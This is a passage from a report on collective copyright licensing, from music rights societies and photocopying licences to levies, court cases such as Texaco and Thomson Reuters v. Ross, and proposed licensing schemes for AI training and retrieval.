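The collective then has to find out what people played. Streaming services report every play. A full count of other uses would cost more than it was worth, so ASCAP and BMI rely partly on samples. They do not record what most bars play, and ASCAP divides the money from bars largely according to what radio and television broadcast. If a local band plays its own songs at a bar, the bar's fees may therefore go mainly to the writers of national hits, although ASCAP and BMI now let members report their own live performances.

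ASCAP assigns credits to each performance. A song that listeners hear in the foreground earns more than background music in a drama, and a performance on a station that pays larger fees earns more than one on a small station. The value of one credit is the available money divided by the total number of credits. Half of a song's earnings normally goes to its writers and half to its publishers.

Suppose a collective receives $100,000 from radio stations and keeps $10,000 for its costs. It monitors one broadcast hour in ten and finds three songs.

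| Song | Sampled plays | Weight | Credits | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a current hit | 50 | 1 | 50 | $45,000 |
| B, an old favourite | 30 | 1 | 30 | $27,000 |
| C, background music | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | $18,000 |

There are 100 credits, so each is worth $900. For songs as common as these, the sample gives a fair approximation.

In the same example, stations also played song D, by an unknown writer, five times in the year. A full count would have earned the writer about $450. But there is a 59 percent chance (0.9 to the fifth power) that all five plays fell outside the monitored hours, in which case the writer receives nothing. There is a 33 percent chance that the sample caught exactly one play, for which the collective pays about $890, the same as for any other sampled play. On average, writers of rarely played songs receive roughly the right amount, but nearly every one of them is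 overpaid or underpaid.

ASCAP also holds a member's balance until it reaches a minimum, which is $1 for electronic payment and $100 for a cheque. It deducts its running costs as well, which it puts at about 10 percent of revenue. For 2024 it reported revenue of $1.835 billion, with $1.696 billion available to its members. BMI reported $1.573 billion in revenue and $1.471 billion in distributions for the year to June 2022. It became a for-profit business soon afterwards and told songwriters that it expected to keep about 15 percent to cover costs and profit.

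### The Internet Licensing Collective

Web publishers have openly copied this model. In September 2025 Doug Leeds, former head of the search site Ask.com, and Eckart Walther, co-creator of the web-feed format RSS, launched a web standard for content licensing and a linked collective rights organization. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) cites ASCAP and BMI as bodies that won creators fair payment by pooling their rights "into a single, indispensable offering."

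One of the projects is a technical standard called Really Simple Licensing (RSL). A robots.txt file can only allow or refuse crawlers, but RSL lets a publisher add machine-readable terms, including a price. A publisher may ask for nothing, credit, a subscription, a payment each time a crawler copies the page, or a payment each time an AI system uses the page in an answer. Version 1.0, released in December 2025, lets a site stay in ordinary search results while refusing use in AI answers, according to RSL Collective's *RSL AI Licensing 1.0 Now an Official Industry Standard* (2025). It also added a "contribution" option, developed with the non-profit Creative Commons, for sites that want AI companies to support free material while keeping it open.

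*The RSL 1.0 Standard*, RSL Collective's evidence to a House of Lords committee, explains that the terms can also vary by user and by country. The newspaper with the lead story could let search engines list the article, let schools use it for free, charge the operator of a commercial chatbot for each answer that uses it, and refuse all AI training on it.

The other project is the collective, which members join for free. It renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) in November 2026 and announced its first customer, Yahoo's AI search service Scout. According to the collective's press release, more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms are behind the launch, as reported in Schwartz (2026), *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*. A publisher can withdraw specific content from the licence or refuse a particular AI company, according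 to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Members may also leave after a month and make their own deals. "We're non-exclusive," the collective's head of partnerships, John Boyden, says in Veseling (2026), *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*.

Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the collective. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) reports that Leeds would not disclose the amount but said it depends on "demand-side revenue", apparently what Scout earns from its users and advertisers. The percentage charged rises as that revenue grows, which Leeds says leaves room for new companies to enter. The collective will keep a share to cover its costs, as ASCAP does, and charges no membership dues.

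A share of revenue is worth little while revenue is small. Scout is free, and Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026) reports that when it launched in January, Yahoo was testing advertisements on only a small percentage of searches. If Scout earned $10 million in a year and paid 15 percent of it, the bottom of the range that the consultancy Mather Economics estimates collective licensing could bring, the collective would receive $1.5 million. After the collective kept a tenth, 3,000 members would receive an average of $450 each. At $1 billion in revenue, the average would be $45,000, a little over half the cost of the newspaper's investigation, so the plan depends on signing services much larger than Scout.

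The payout rules resemble a PRO's credits. Payments depend on how much of a publisher's content the AI service uses and whether the answer credits the publisher. They also depend on whether the service fetches a page, uses it for grounding (checking or supporting an answer against it), or displays its substance to the reader. Deck (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of "Spotify-like" collective AI content licensing model*, quotes Guaglione's example of a publisher whose page was used to check a fact, which might receive less than the Associated Press would for detailed election results that the answer displays and attributes to it.

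Leeds compares the system to Spotify but says that articles differ from one another in ways that songs do not, which is why the collective wrote its own rules. Those rules give weight to credit, but because the total fee depends on revenue, naming a source costs Yahoo nothing extra and only changes how publishers share the money. A publisher whose work Scout uses without credit gets no visitors from the answer and a smaller payment, although it arguably loses more than a publisher that is named.

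Yahoo is also an unusual first customer because it publishes news and finance pages, supported RSL from the first day, and has an employee on the committee that directs the standard. Its agreement shows that the system can operate, but is weak evidence of what an AI company with no stake in publishing would pay.

Yahoo was the only licensee the collective named at its launch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft were missing, and several of them are building alternatives. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that Google has been expanding its own scheme, which pays publishers by value. Microsoft has a marketplace for publishers' content, which Yahoo has also joined. Less than three weeks after the ILC's launch, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the magazine publisher had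 signed a separate multi-year agreement.

### How far the comparison holds

ASCAP's early years suggest why the large AI companies are waiting. From 1914 ASCAP had members, a lawyer and a licence to sell, but the courts did not confirm that restaurants needed the licence until *Herbert v. Shanley* in 1917. The ILC is now in the position ASCAP was in before that ruling. The pending fair use rulings could establish that AI companies need its licence, or they could leave it with nothing to sell for training. Its prospects look better for retrieval, where the fair use defence is probably weaker.

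Denmark shows how little a pool can achieve without that confirmation. Almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates through one collective, so an AI company cannot replace its members with other Danish newsrooms as easily as the radio networks replaced ASCAP's songs. Google, Bing and other search engines have interim agreements to pay the collective for the snippets in their results, but OpenAI has no agreement with it. The collective's chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google do not dispute having trained on Danish articles but will not pay for them. The collective announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

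ASCAP can also act against people who refuse its licence. An investigator records the songs played in a bar, and the members who own them sue for statutory damages. RSL is much harder to enforce. The trade publication Digiday points out that such standards work only if AI companies choose to honour them. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis, an RSL supporter, that OpenAI had unlawfully bypassed the publisher's robots.txt file. He reasoned that the file is a request to crawlers to stay out and does not control access. A publisher can still sue for copyright infringement, or pay a network company such as Cloudflare, which supports RSL, to block crawlers. Blocking works better than a notice, but it doesn't affect copies that a company already has.

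Songs are also easier to identify than the contents of articles. When a band performs someone else's song, ASCAP still pays the songwriter. But suppose a rival site rewrites the newspaper's story about lead, and Scout retrieves the rewrite. Payment based on the page retrieved would go to the rival, because nobody owns the facts that both pages report. The lack of ownership also limits the demand for licences. A bar cannot play a song without using the songwriter's notes, but an AI service may be able to report the newspaper's findings without using its wording. The publisher would still have a claim over the copying, but a narrower one than a composer has.

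Use is easier to measure in AI retrieval than on radio. An AI service can log every page it fetches and every link it displays, so the collective could pay from a full count, and payment to the writer of song D would not depend on chance. The collective would need a right to audit the licensee to check that it reports its logs honestly. Training offers no such record of use, which is why Sag argues that an ASCAP-style body for training would fail.

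Supporters can fairly say that the need for pooling is greater on the web than it was in music. Boyden says that AI companies want to avoid 100,000 separate contracts, and few bloggers will receive an offer like Condé Nast's. But an Infojustice article, while accepting that collective licences can cut the cost of dealing for both sides, says that the organizations that run them often fail to deliver this benefit.

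### Monopoly and the supervised price

Antitrust law normally forbids 3,000 publishers from agreeing on a price for their work. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* lists antitrust among the unresolved risks of RSL. The danger to the public is that a pool containing most good sources could charge far more than its members would if they competed, a fee only the richest AI companies could afford.

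The ILC copied the features that helped ASCAP and BMI in 1979. Its members may sell separately, and its licence offers an AI company something that no publisher could offer alone. The defence is strongest for small sites, which have no practical way to reach an AI company. It is weaker for the largest publishers because they can bargain individually, as Condé Nast's agreement with Meta shows, much as film producers could with composers. A court might ask why these publishers need to be in the pool.

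ASCAP and BMI also operated under consent decrees, but the ILC has none, so no court can order it to license an AI company or decide what percentage would be reasonable. Court supervision would answer much of the monopoly objection, because a collective that must accept every applicant at a price a judge can review has little to gain from refusing or overcharging. It would help small AI companies most, since being shut out would hurt them most.

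ASCAP's dispute with the internet radio service Pandora shows what publishers would be accepting with a rate court. Denise Cote, the judge who had ordered the website Fly to delay its stock headlines, heard the case. ASCAP wanted a rate that rose to 3 percent of Pandora's revenue by 2014. In March of that year Cote set 1.85 percent for the whole period from 2011 to 2015, and an appeals court upheld it. Songwriters complained that Pandora was paying record companies about half its revenue for the recordings of the same songs. Court supervision let Pandora play everything in ASCAP's repertoire during the dispute. But judges tend to take past agreements as their guide, so a low early price can last for decades. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) similarly warns that the prices and intermediaries' fees now taking shape for AI will be hard to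 change.

Supervision would also limit publishers' power to refuse licences. Several large music publishers tried to withdraw only their digital rights from ASCAP so that they could bargain with Pandora themselves. Cote ruled in 2013 that the decree did not allow this because, if ASCAP could license a publisher's songs at all, it had to license them to every applicant. The ILC promises that its members can refuse one AI company and accept another. They would lose that choice under a decree like ASCAP's unless they left the collective altogether.

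## Licences for copying at work and in class: photocopying and its AI successor

Photocopiers spread through offices, libraries and universities in the 1960s, and publishers of journals and textbooks could neither see the copying nor charge for it. ASCAP can send an investigator to a bar to write down what the band plays, but nobody could do that for every photocopier. Collectives called reprographic rights organizations (RROs) eventually began charging for the copying. The American one, the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), sells companies permission to copy articles and now also to use them with AI.

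Suppose an engineering consultancy has 200 employees who each copy 30 articles a year, or 6,000 copies in total. If publishers would accept $3 a copy, and finding the right publisher and asking permission takes ten minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, the firm would spend $30,000 on getting permission and $18,000 on the fees themselves. Few firms would do this, so staff copy without permission and the publishers get nothing. An annual licence for $18,000 pays the publishers the full amount and saves the firm the cost of asking.

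Gervais and Finlay (2026) make this argument at length in *Collective Management*. Daniel Gervais is a law professor and Erin Finlay is a copyright lawyer. CCC, which sells such licences, published their paper. They add that collective licences can protect confidentiality. A drug company, for example, may not want to tell a publisher which articles its chemists are reading.

The consultancy will pay $18,000 only if copying without permission is, or might be, illegal. American courts took more than 25 years to decide whether it was.

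### The libraries that copied for free

In 1968 Williams & Wilkins, a medical publisher, sued the US government over photocopying at the National Library of Medicine and the library of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH library subscribed to about 3,000 journals, usually buying two copies of each, and gave researchers free photocopies of any article they asked for. In 1970 it filled about 86,000 requests, totalling about 930,000 pages.

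A trial judge sided with the publisher, but in 1973 the Court of Claims, which heard such suits against the government, reversed the decision by four votes to three in *Williams & Wilkins v. United States*. The majority found no proof of harm, since subscriptions to the journals had been growing. It thought a ban would damage medical research and that Congress should settle the question. It also refused to count the licence fees the publisher said it was losing, because whether the publisher had a right to charge them was the point in dispute.

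The Supreme Court split four to four in 1975. The tie left the lower court's ruling for the libraries in place but set no precedent, so it gave other copiers little guidance.

Congress was already rewriting the copyright act. The 1976 version lets libraries make single copies for readers but not copy systematically, and legislators encouraged publishers and users to set up a clearing house for other copying. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) opened in 1978, when the act took effect. At first, publishers printed a code and a price on the first page of each article, and users reported and paid for each copy. Large companies found the counting tiresome, so in 1983 CCC began selling an annual licence, estimating the fee from surveys of each company's copying. Germany avoided counting by putting a levy on copying machines.

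### One scientist's filing cabinet

The oil company Texaco employed 400 to 500 research scientists. In 1985 the American Geophysical Union and 82 other publishers sued Texaco over the articles its scientists photocopied. To keep the trial manageable, the two sides agreed to examine the files of one scientist chosen at random, Donald Chickering, a chemical engineer in Beacon, New York.

Texaco bought three subscriptions to the *Journal of Catalysis* and passed the issues around its staff. Chickering, a Texaco employee, copied whatever looked useful so that he could keep it. His files contained copies of eight items from the journal, five of which he never used.

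In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court in New York ruled two to one for the publishers. Chief Judge Jon Newman wrote that Chickering, a Texaco scientist, had copied articles mainly to build a personal archive, which served the same purpose as buying another copy of the journal. The publishers' evidence of lost subscriptions was weak, because few people would buy a year of a journal to get one article. Their evidence of lost licence fees was much stronger, because the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC) was already selling other companies the permission that Texaco needed and had not paid for.

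Texaco's lawyers argued, as the Court of Claims had accepted in 1973, that counting lost licence fees as harm to the publisher is circular. The publisher is entitled to a fee only if the copying is unfair, so a court can't tell whether the publisher has lost one without first deciding whether the copying is fair.

Newman accepted that this was a real danger. A copier could always have paid something, so a court that counted every unpaid fee would find market harm in every case. He therefore counted only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". For example, novelists don't sell licences for hostile reviews, so a critic who quotes a novel doesn't deprive its author of a fee that counts. But photocopying did have a working market for licences. Newman thought it sensible to treat an unpaid use as less fair when there is an easy way to pay for it, and he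 noted that Congress had encouraged the clearing house.

His answer partly avoids the circularity, because a judge can check whether companies are buying a licence without first deciding whether they had to. But some companies buy one because they fear losing in court, so their purchases partly reflect a guess about the law. Judge Dennis Jacobs similarly argued in his dissent that the market would develop only if courts rejected Texaco's defence, so the majority was relying on a market that its own ruling would help to create. He also doubted that CCC's scheme was reasonable while many journals remained outside it.

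In 2007 the law professor James Gibson described a wider pattern in which cautious companies buy licences they may not need, courts treat the purchases as proof of a market, and free use shrinks, though nobody chose that result. Texaco also took the cautious course in the end. It settled in 1995, paid a seven-figure sum and agreed to hold CCC licences for five years.

In 2006 the same appeals court limited Newman's reasoning in a way that matters for AI. A publisher had printed small pictures of seven Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band, after failing to agree on a fee with the company that owned them. The court held that the use was transformative because the posters served as historical illustrations, and that an owner cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use just by offering to license it. Under the two decisions, an available licence weighs heavily against copying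 a work for its original purpose but hardly at all against copying it for a new one.

Whether a publisher offers a licence can affect whether classroom copying counts as fair use. Three academic publishers sued Georgia State University in 2008 over book extracts that its teachers had posted online for students. An appeals court told the trial judge to consider, for each extract, whether the publisher had offered a digital licence at a reasonable price. In 2020, the judge found most of the 48 disputed uses fair. Publishers that had offered no such licence had a weaker case, which gave them a good reason to join CCC's schemes.

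### What happened when Canada stopped requiring a licence

Canada's Supreme Court resolved the circularity dispute the other way. In a 2004 case about a Toronto law library that photocopied judgments and textbook extracts for lawyers, it held that the availability of a licence is irrelevant to whether copying is fair. The court reasoned that publishers could otherwise enlarge their rights by offering to sell permission for things people were already free to do.

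Schools and universities kept paying Access Copyright, the RRO for Canada outside Quebec, for some years after that. Universities paid C$3.38 a year for each full-time student, plus 10 cents a page for course packs, which are bundles of photocopied readings sold to students. In 2010 Access Copyright asked the Copyright Board, the tribunal that approves collectives' tariffs, to replace both charges with C$45 per student. York University in Toronto was among the institutions that stopped paying.

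Two changes in 2012 made it easier for Canadian schools and universities to copy without a licence. The Supreme Court held that teachers' copying of short extracts for their classes may be fair dealing, the Canadian counterpart of fair use, and Parliament added education to the purposes fair dealing covers. Schools and universities adopted guidelines allowing free copying of an article, a chapter or up to a tenth of a book, and most let their licences lapse.

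Access Copyright sued York for payment under a tariff that the Board had approved on an interim basis. The Supreme Court ruled against it unanimously in *York University v. Access Copyright* (2021). Justice Rosalie Abella wrote that a tariff limits what a collective may charge people who choose its licence but doesn't compel anyone to choose it. Only a copyright owner can sue an unlicensed copier for infringement, and Access Copyright didn't own the copyright in any of the books. The lower courts had found York's guidelines unfair. Abella declined to rule on whether they were fair, but she criticized those courts for considering the copying only from the university's perspective and not the students'. Publishers can still sue, but they have to bring separate cases against each university over particular extracts.

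Access Copyright says its income from education fell by more than 80 percent within five years of 2012. The engineering consultancy example shows why a wider exception can have such a large effect. If the law made nine-tenths of the firm's copying free, the remaining 600 copies would be worth $1,800, and the firm might stop making them. The licence would then lose nearly all its value, although staff would copy almost as much as before. Gervais and Finlay, who favour licences, accept the general point that the scope of fair use and fair dealing affects what a licence is worth.

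Publishers and authors say the loss damaged Canadian educational publishing. They point to Oxford University Press, which closed its Canadian schools division, and to unpaid royalties that Access Copyright puts at nearly C$200 million. Smaller presses that publish Canadian history or poetry for schools had relied on the royalty cheques because their sales were low.

Universities reply that they still spend more than C$300 million a year on library materials, much of it now on digital subscriptions that already let them share articles with students. In their view, Access Copyright was charging for a kind of copying that had largely disappeared. They also blame second-hand books, rentals and free online textbooks for falling textbook sales.

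The universities' spending figure doesn't resolve the small presses' complaint, because most of that money goes to large international journal publishers. The closures don't prove the publishers' case, since textbooks were under several pressures at once. The evidence firmly supports only the claim that Access Copyright lost its income. Two parliamentary committees examined the dispute in 2019 and disagreed. One wanted to end educational fair dealing wherever a work is commercially available, which would have brought Canada close to Newman's rule. The other declined to recommend this and asked the two sides to negotiate.

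### What the AI licences permit

In July 2024 CCC added AI rights to the annual licences it sells to companies, and from July 2026 it extended AI rights to its licence for American universities. It has also announced a separate licence for developers who train AI systems for use outside their own organization. Gervais and Finlay describe similar licences in Australia and in Britain, where the Copyright Licensing Agency runs a scheme with two bodies representing authors and publishers.

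| Licence | Buyer | Permitted | Outside the licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC annual licence, with AI rights | Companies, and US universities from July 2026 | Internal use, such as machine learning, text analysis and summaries | An AI product for the public |
| CCC training licence | AI developers | Training systems for outside use | Works whose owners haven't joined |
| UK Generative AI Training Licence | AI developers | Training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) and retrieval | Works whose owners haven't joined |
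| Australian business licence, as extended in 2025 | Companies | Putting news articles into AI prompts and sharing the output with colleagues | Training a model, or publishing the output |

Most cases depend on whether the use is internal or public. Suppose the consultancy holds a CCC annual licence that includes the newspaper. An engineer may put the lead story into an AI tool, ask for a summary and send it to a colleague. The firm may also use licensed articles to build a search tool for its own staff, but may not sell that tool to other firms. The licence does not cover a resident who asks a chatbot about the same story at home, or the AI company, which copied the story to train its model and may copy it again to answer the resident. Those uses need one of the developers' licences or a direct agreement with the newspaper, unless they are fair use.

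An office licence also can't make an AI company's earlier copying lawful. If the consultancy pays CCC and its staff use a chatbot whose maker trained on unlicensed articles, the publishers receive a fee for the prompts but nothing for the training. A headline that CCC "licenses AI" can therefore mislead AI companies into thinking their customers have paid on their behalf. It can also lead publishers to expect income from AI companies, the largest users of their work, when the money comes from those companies' customers.

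The internal licences are nevertheless the part of the scheme most likely to work. Companies have bought the photocopying version for decades, and adding permission for AI use needs no new negotiation. Many of the uses may be fair use and need no licence, as Gervais and Finlay acknowledge when they recommend licences for journal summaries "that go beyond fair use". But company lawyers dislike uncertainty, and a company that buys a licence is partly paying to avoid it.

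Collective licences for AI developers are less certain to succeed. Gervais and Finlay suggest that a developer training on millions of books could buy a blanket licence from a collective. But the only buyers of training rights they name are OpenAI, which made its own agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axel Springer and News Corp, and Anthropic, which is paying $1.5 billion to settle a class action. They think direct deals suit a large owner with a famous catalogue and collectives suit everyone else. That leaves the collectives representing the owners with the least bargaining power, and a developer that doesn't need any particular owner's work may decide not to buy a collective licence at all.

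RROs also need permission from their own members. An author who allowed photocopying in 1995 did not thereby agree to AI training, and Gervais and Finlay expect collectives to need clearer mandates for it. Collectives will also need better technology, since the old surveys of copying can't measure training. Authors and publishers will then have to agree on how to split the money.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* and the market for training data

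CCC's licences could matter in court even if few AI companies buy them, because under Newman's reasoning a working licensing market weighs against those who copy without paying. The first appeals court to rule on AI training considered that question in September 2026.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court judgments for lawyers. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of each legal point in a judgment. Three Toronto computer science students founded Ross Intelligence, which wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions by quoting judgments. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, Ross asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

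Ross then hired a contractor, which produced about 25,000 memos for training. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, which the writers labelled as great, good, topical or irrelevant answers. They based many of the questions on headnotes, and the passages labelled "great" were most often those Westlaw had linked to the same headnote. The trial judge found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so close that no reasonable juror could deny it. Ross advertised its service as a rival to Westlaw, and some law firms switched to it.

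In the appeals court's opinion, Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair, because it had used them for a very similar purpose in a product meant to compete directly with Westlaw. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through her reasoning factor by factor. Although Ross's customers never saw a headnote, both Westlaw and Ross used headnotes to help lawyers find law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Earlier cases had allowed programmers to copy software when they had no other way to make their own programs work with it. Ross, by contrast, could have written its questions from about ten million uncopyrighted judgments but took the headnotes because that was easier, which the court held did not justify copying.

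Chickering's photocopies had failed for much the same reason. He could have walked back to the library, and Texaco could have bought another subscription.

In 2023 the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left the question of market harm to a jury. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he later decided it himself because Ross had not produced enough evidence that its product was no substitute for Westlaw, or that there was no potential market for training data. Ross therefore had the burden of proof even for a market that might not exist yet.

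The appeals court agreed that the fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters. Brinsa attributes this mainly to Ross's attempt to replace Westlaw in its own market. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, emphasizes a second market, the licensing of headnotes for AI training, and quotes the opinion as finding that it is "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had trained its own search tools on the headnotes but had not licensed them to outsiders for training. The court did not accept that the lack of outside customers meant there was no market.

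Mills's title makes the ruling sound broader than it was. The court considered the developing licence market alongside other factors, including that Ross had built a direct substitute with a purpose much like the original's. The opinion does not establish that a developing licence market defeats fair use by itself.

The licensing passage still goes further than Newman did. Texaco could have bought CCC's licence at any time, and its failure to do so was part of what made the copying unfair. Ross asked for a licence, but Thomson Reuters refused. A rule that counts lost fees in a market where the owner won't sell has little to do with making payment convenient. Its defenders can answer that copyright includes the right to refuse, and that Thomson Reuters was itself making money by using the headnotes as training data. But on that reasoning, any publisher that trains its own model could claim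 a training market and keep everyone else out of it.

Copyright owners have welcomed the decision. One example is *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies on their behalf. The case for worry is that the court looked at what the finished product was for and gave little weight to the fact that customers did not see the copying. If judges treat a chatbot that answers questions about the news as serving the same purpose as a newspaper, the companies behind it would face the same difficulty as Ross, and with far more licences on sale than when Ross was copying.

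Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The group represents authors who want their work to circulate widely. The doctrine plausibly applies to headnotes, because Thomson Reuters tells its editors to generally follow the judge's language and to keep each note under 800 characters where possible, which leaves limited room for choice. The court reasoned that somebody had to select the points of law and decide how to phrase them. It left open whether a headnote that copies a judge's sentence word for word would qualify.

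Matthew Sag also objected to the trial judge's version of the fair use ruling. In Sag (2025), *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, he finds little explanation of why Ross's hidden copying differed from Google's scanning of books, which courts had allowed. The appeals court did explain that Google's search tool could send readers to the books, whereas Ross wanted lawyers to leave Westlaw.

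Ross's system wrote nothing of its own, and the appeals court emphasized that the case was not about generative AI. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. Chatbot makers can argue that their copying differs from Ross's in necessity as well as purpose. Ross could have written its questions from free judgments, but the books and articles used to train a model to write are much harder to replace.

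Courts remain divided over whether to count lost licensing fees for training. The two California judges who found for Anthropic and Meta in 2025 both refused to count them, one expressly to avoid circularity. The U.S. Copyright Office took a position closer to Newman's that year. It said that unlicensed training should count as less fair where licences that meet developers' needs are available, and that the case for fair use is stronger where the obstacles to licensing can't be overcome.

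Judge Stein, in New York, has to follow *Texaco* and the Grateful Dead ruling, but not the Ross decision, which comes from an appeals court in Philadelphia. The publishers' growing list of licences will count for little if he decides that training is transformative. Otherwise, every licence that CCC or a newspaper has sold for the same use becomes evidence against OpenAI. Publishers have an easier case on retrieval, because a chatbot that copies this morning's article to tell a reader what is in it uses the article much as Chickering used the ones he photocopied.

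## Payment set by law: levies, statutory licences and extended licences

A collective can sell a licence only to a company that wants one, but a legislature can make an AI developer pay anyway. In exchange, the law usually removes the author's right to refuse, so anyone may use the work at a price the author did not choose.

One argument for that exchange is that a single owner's veto isn't enough to get a reasonable price. Suppose a developer trains on a million websites, which together add $100 million to the value of its model. Losing any one site would cost the developer perhaps a cent, because the other 999,999 cover nearly the same ground. If it bargained with each owner separately, it would never offer any of them more than a cent, and would pay at most $10,000 in total. A law that charges for the collection as a whole avoids this problem. It also keeps work available when nobody can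 find the owner, and gives a new AI company the same terms as OpenAI.

### A charge on the machine

Germany turned to a levy after its music rights society, GEMA, failed to license people who copied music at home. In 1955 Germany's highest civil court held that taping music privately without permission infringed copyright. GEMA then asked for the identities of people who bought tape recorders so that it could pursue them. The court refused in 1964, because enforcing the right would have meant prying into people's homes. A year later the legislature allowed private copying and made recorder manufacturers pay a levy of up to 5 percent of the recorders' selling price. In 1985 it extended the levy to photocopiers and blank tapes.

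Since 2008, collecting societies and manufacturers' associations have negotiated the charge for each type of device. If they can't agree, an arbitration board at the patent office proposes a figure, and either side may go to court. The charge for a smartphone sold to a consumer has been €6.25. Manufacturers and importers pay it to a central office, the ZPÜ, which passes the money to the societies for music, text, film and pictures. The societies divide it using data on broadcasts and sales, and surveys of what people copy, since nobody knows what is on a given phone.

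This makes a levy cheap to collect but imprecise in both who pays and who gets paid. Someone who never copies a song pays as much as someone who copies thousands. In 2010 the European Union's highest court narrowed the levy by ruling that countries may not charge it on equipment that businesses clearly buy for purposes other than private copying.

### Two cents a song

Player pianos read music from holes punched in a paper roll. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a roll was not a copy of the song, so composers earned nothing from it. Congress wanted to give composers rights over the rolls, but one manufacturer, the Aeolian Company, had already signed exclusive contracts with many of the leading music publishers and would have controlled the market. The 1909 copyright act therefore created a statutory licence, now called the mechanical licence. Once a songwriter had allowed one recording,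 anyone else could make another by paying two cents a copy.

The payment is made for each copy sold, so it tracks use much more closely than a levy does. The weakness was the price, which Congress left at two cents until 1978 while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. The fixed rate also worked as a ceiling, since no record company would agree to pay more than the law required. The Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three federal judges, now reviews the rate periodically. It reached 12.7 cents in 2025.

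Streaming services get a blanket version of this licence and pay mainly a percentage of revenue. A body called the Mechanical Licensing Collective matches each recording to its songwriters. In 2021 the services handed it $424 million they had set aside over the years for songs whose owners they had failed to identify, which shows that a law can require payment without ensuring that the money reaches the owners.

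Since 1978, American cable companies have been allowed to retransmit distant broadcast stations if they pay the Copyright Office a fee based largely on their revenue. Film studios, sports leagues and other groups then argue over their shares of the money, partly using surveys that ask cable operators what each kind of programme was worth to them. The judges who decide the shares did not settle those for 2010 to 2013 until 2019.

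### The Nordic extended licence

Swedish broadcasters also asked for a statutory licence, but did not get one. *Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) describes how the Nordic public broadcasters operated around 1960. They had contracts with the music societies, but could not check whether every song they played belonged to a member. They played the songs anyway, and the societies promised to cover any claims by non-members. This was practical but illegal, and the broadcasters still risked criminal penalties.

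Authors' groups rejected a statutory licence as too great an intrusion on their rights, and legislators chose to extend existing contracts instead. When a society that represents enough authors in a field freely agrees on a price with a user, the law applies the agreement to similar works by non-members, who receive payment and may opt out. Without an agreement, there is no licence.

The Nordic countries extended the design to photocopying in schools around 1980. Schools could not record each copy, so they often paid a lump sum based on samples from a few institutions. The law required societies to treat non-members like members when dividing the money, and entitled non-members to individual payment if they could prove how much of their work the schools had copied. It also provided for mediation when negotiations stalled.

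Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive permits extended licences across the union. The use must be well defined and so widespread that asking each owner would be impractical. The collecting society must be representative, treat non-members equally and tell them how to opt out. Axhamn, a Swedish law professor, thinks these licences suit AI training. He expects many owners to use their existing European right to opt out of text mining, so developers will need more permissions than individual contracts can supply. He warns that extended licences depend on societies that authors and users trust, which the Nordic countries built up over decades and others may lack.

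### The strike that paid a profession

All three designs pay the owners of works. American musicians in the 1940s had no federal copyright in their recordings, because the law did not cover recordings until 1972. A band earned a fee for the recording session, and its record then played in jukeboxes and on radio stations that had once hired live bands.

On August 1, 1942, James Petrillo, president of the American Federation of Musicians, stopped the union's members from making records. For a while the companies released recordings they had stockpiled and recorded singers, who were outside the union. Decca gave in after about a year. Columbia and RCA Victor gave in in November 1944, after Petrillo had refused President Roosevelt's request to call off the ban. The companies agreed to pay the union between a quarter of a cent and five cents for each new record sold, depending on its price. The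 union used the money to hire musicians for free public concerts.

A musician could therefore benefit without having played on any record, and the fund paid for new performances instead of rewarding old ones. Congress restricted employers' payments to unions in 1947, and after another recording ban in 1948 an independent trustee took charge of a new fund. In the 1950s, studio musicians in Los Angeles rebelled because income from their work went to people who had never entered a studio. Some formed a rival union in 1958, and from 1964 the record companies sent part of the money directly to the musicians who made the records.

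### Proposals for AI

In 2024, the law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed letting copyright owners withdraw their works from AI systems and charging AI providers a levy to compensate owners for works used without consent.

In 2023 Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, proposed that AI providers pay a lump sum for what their systems produce, because machine-made writing, music and pictures can displace human work. Collecting societies would spend the money through their social and cultural funds, much as the musicians' union paid for concerts. Charging for output also avoids giving developers a reason to train in a country without a levy. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a legal analysis published in 2026, cites his warning that a fee on training comes too early, before a developer has anything to sell.

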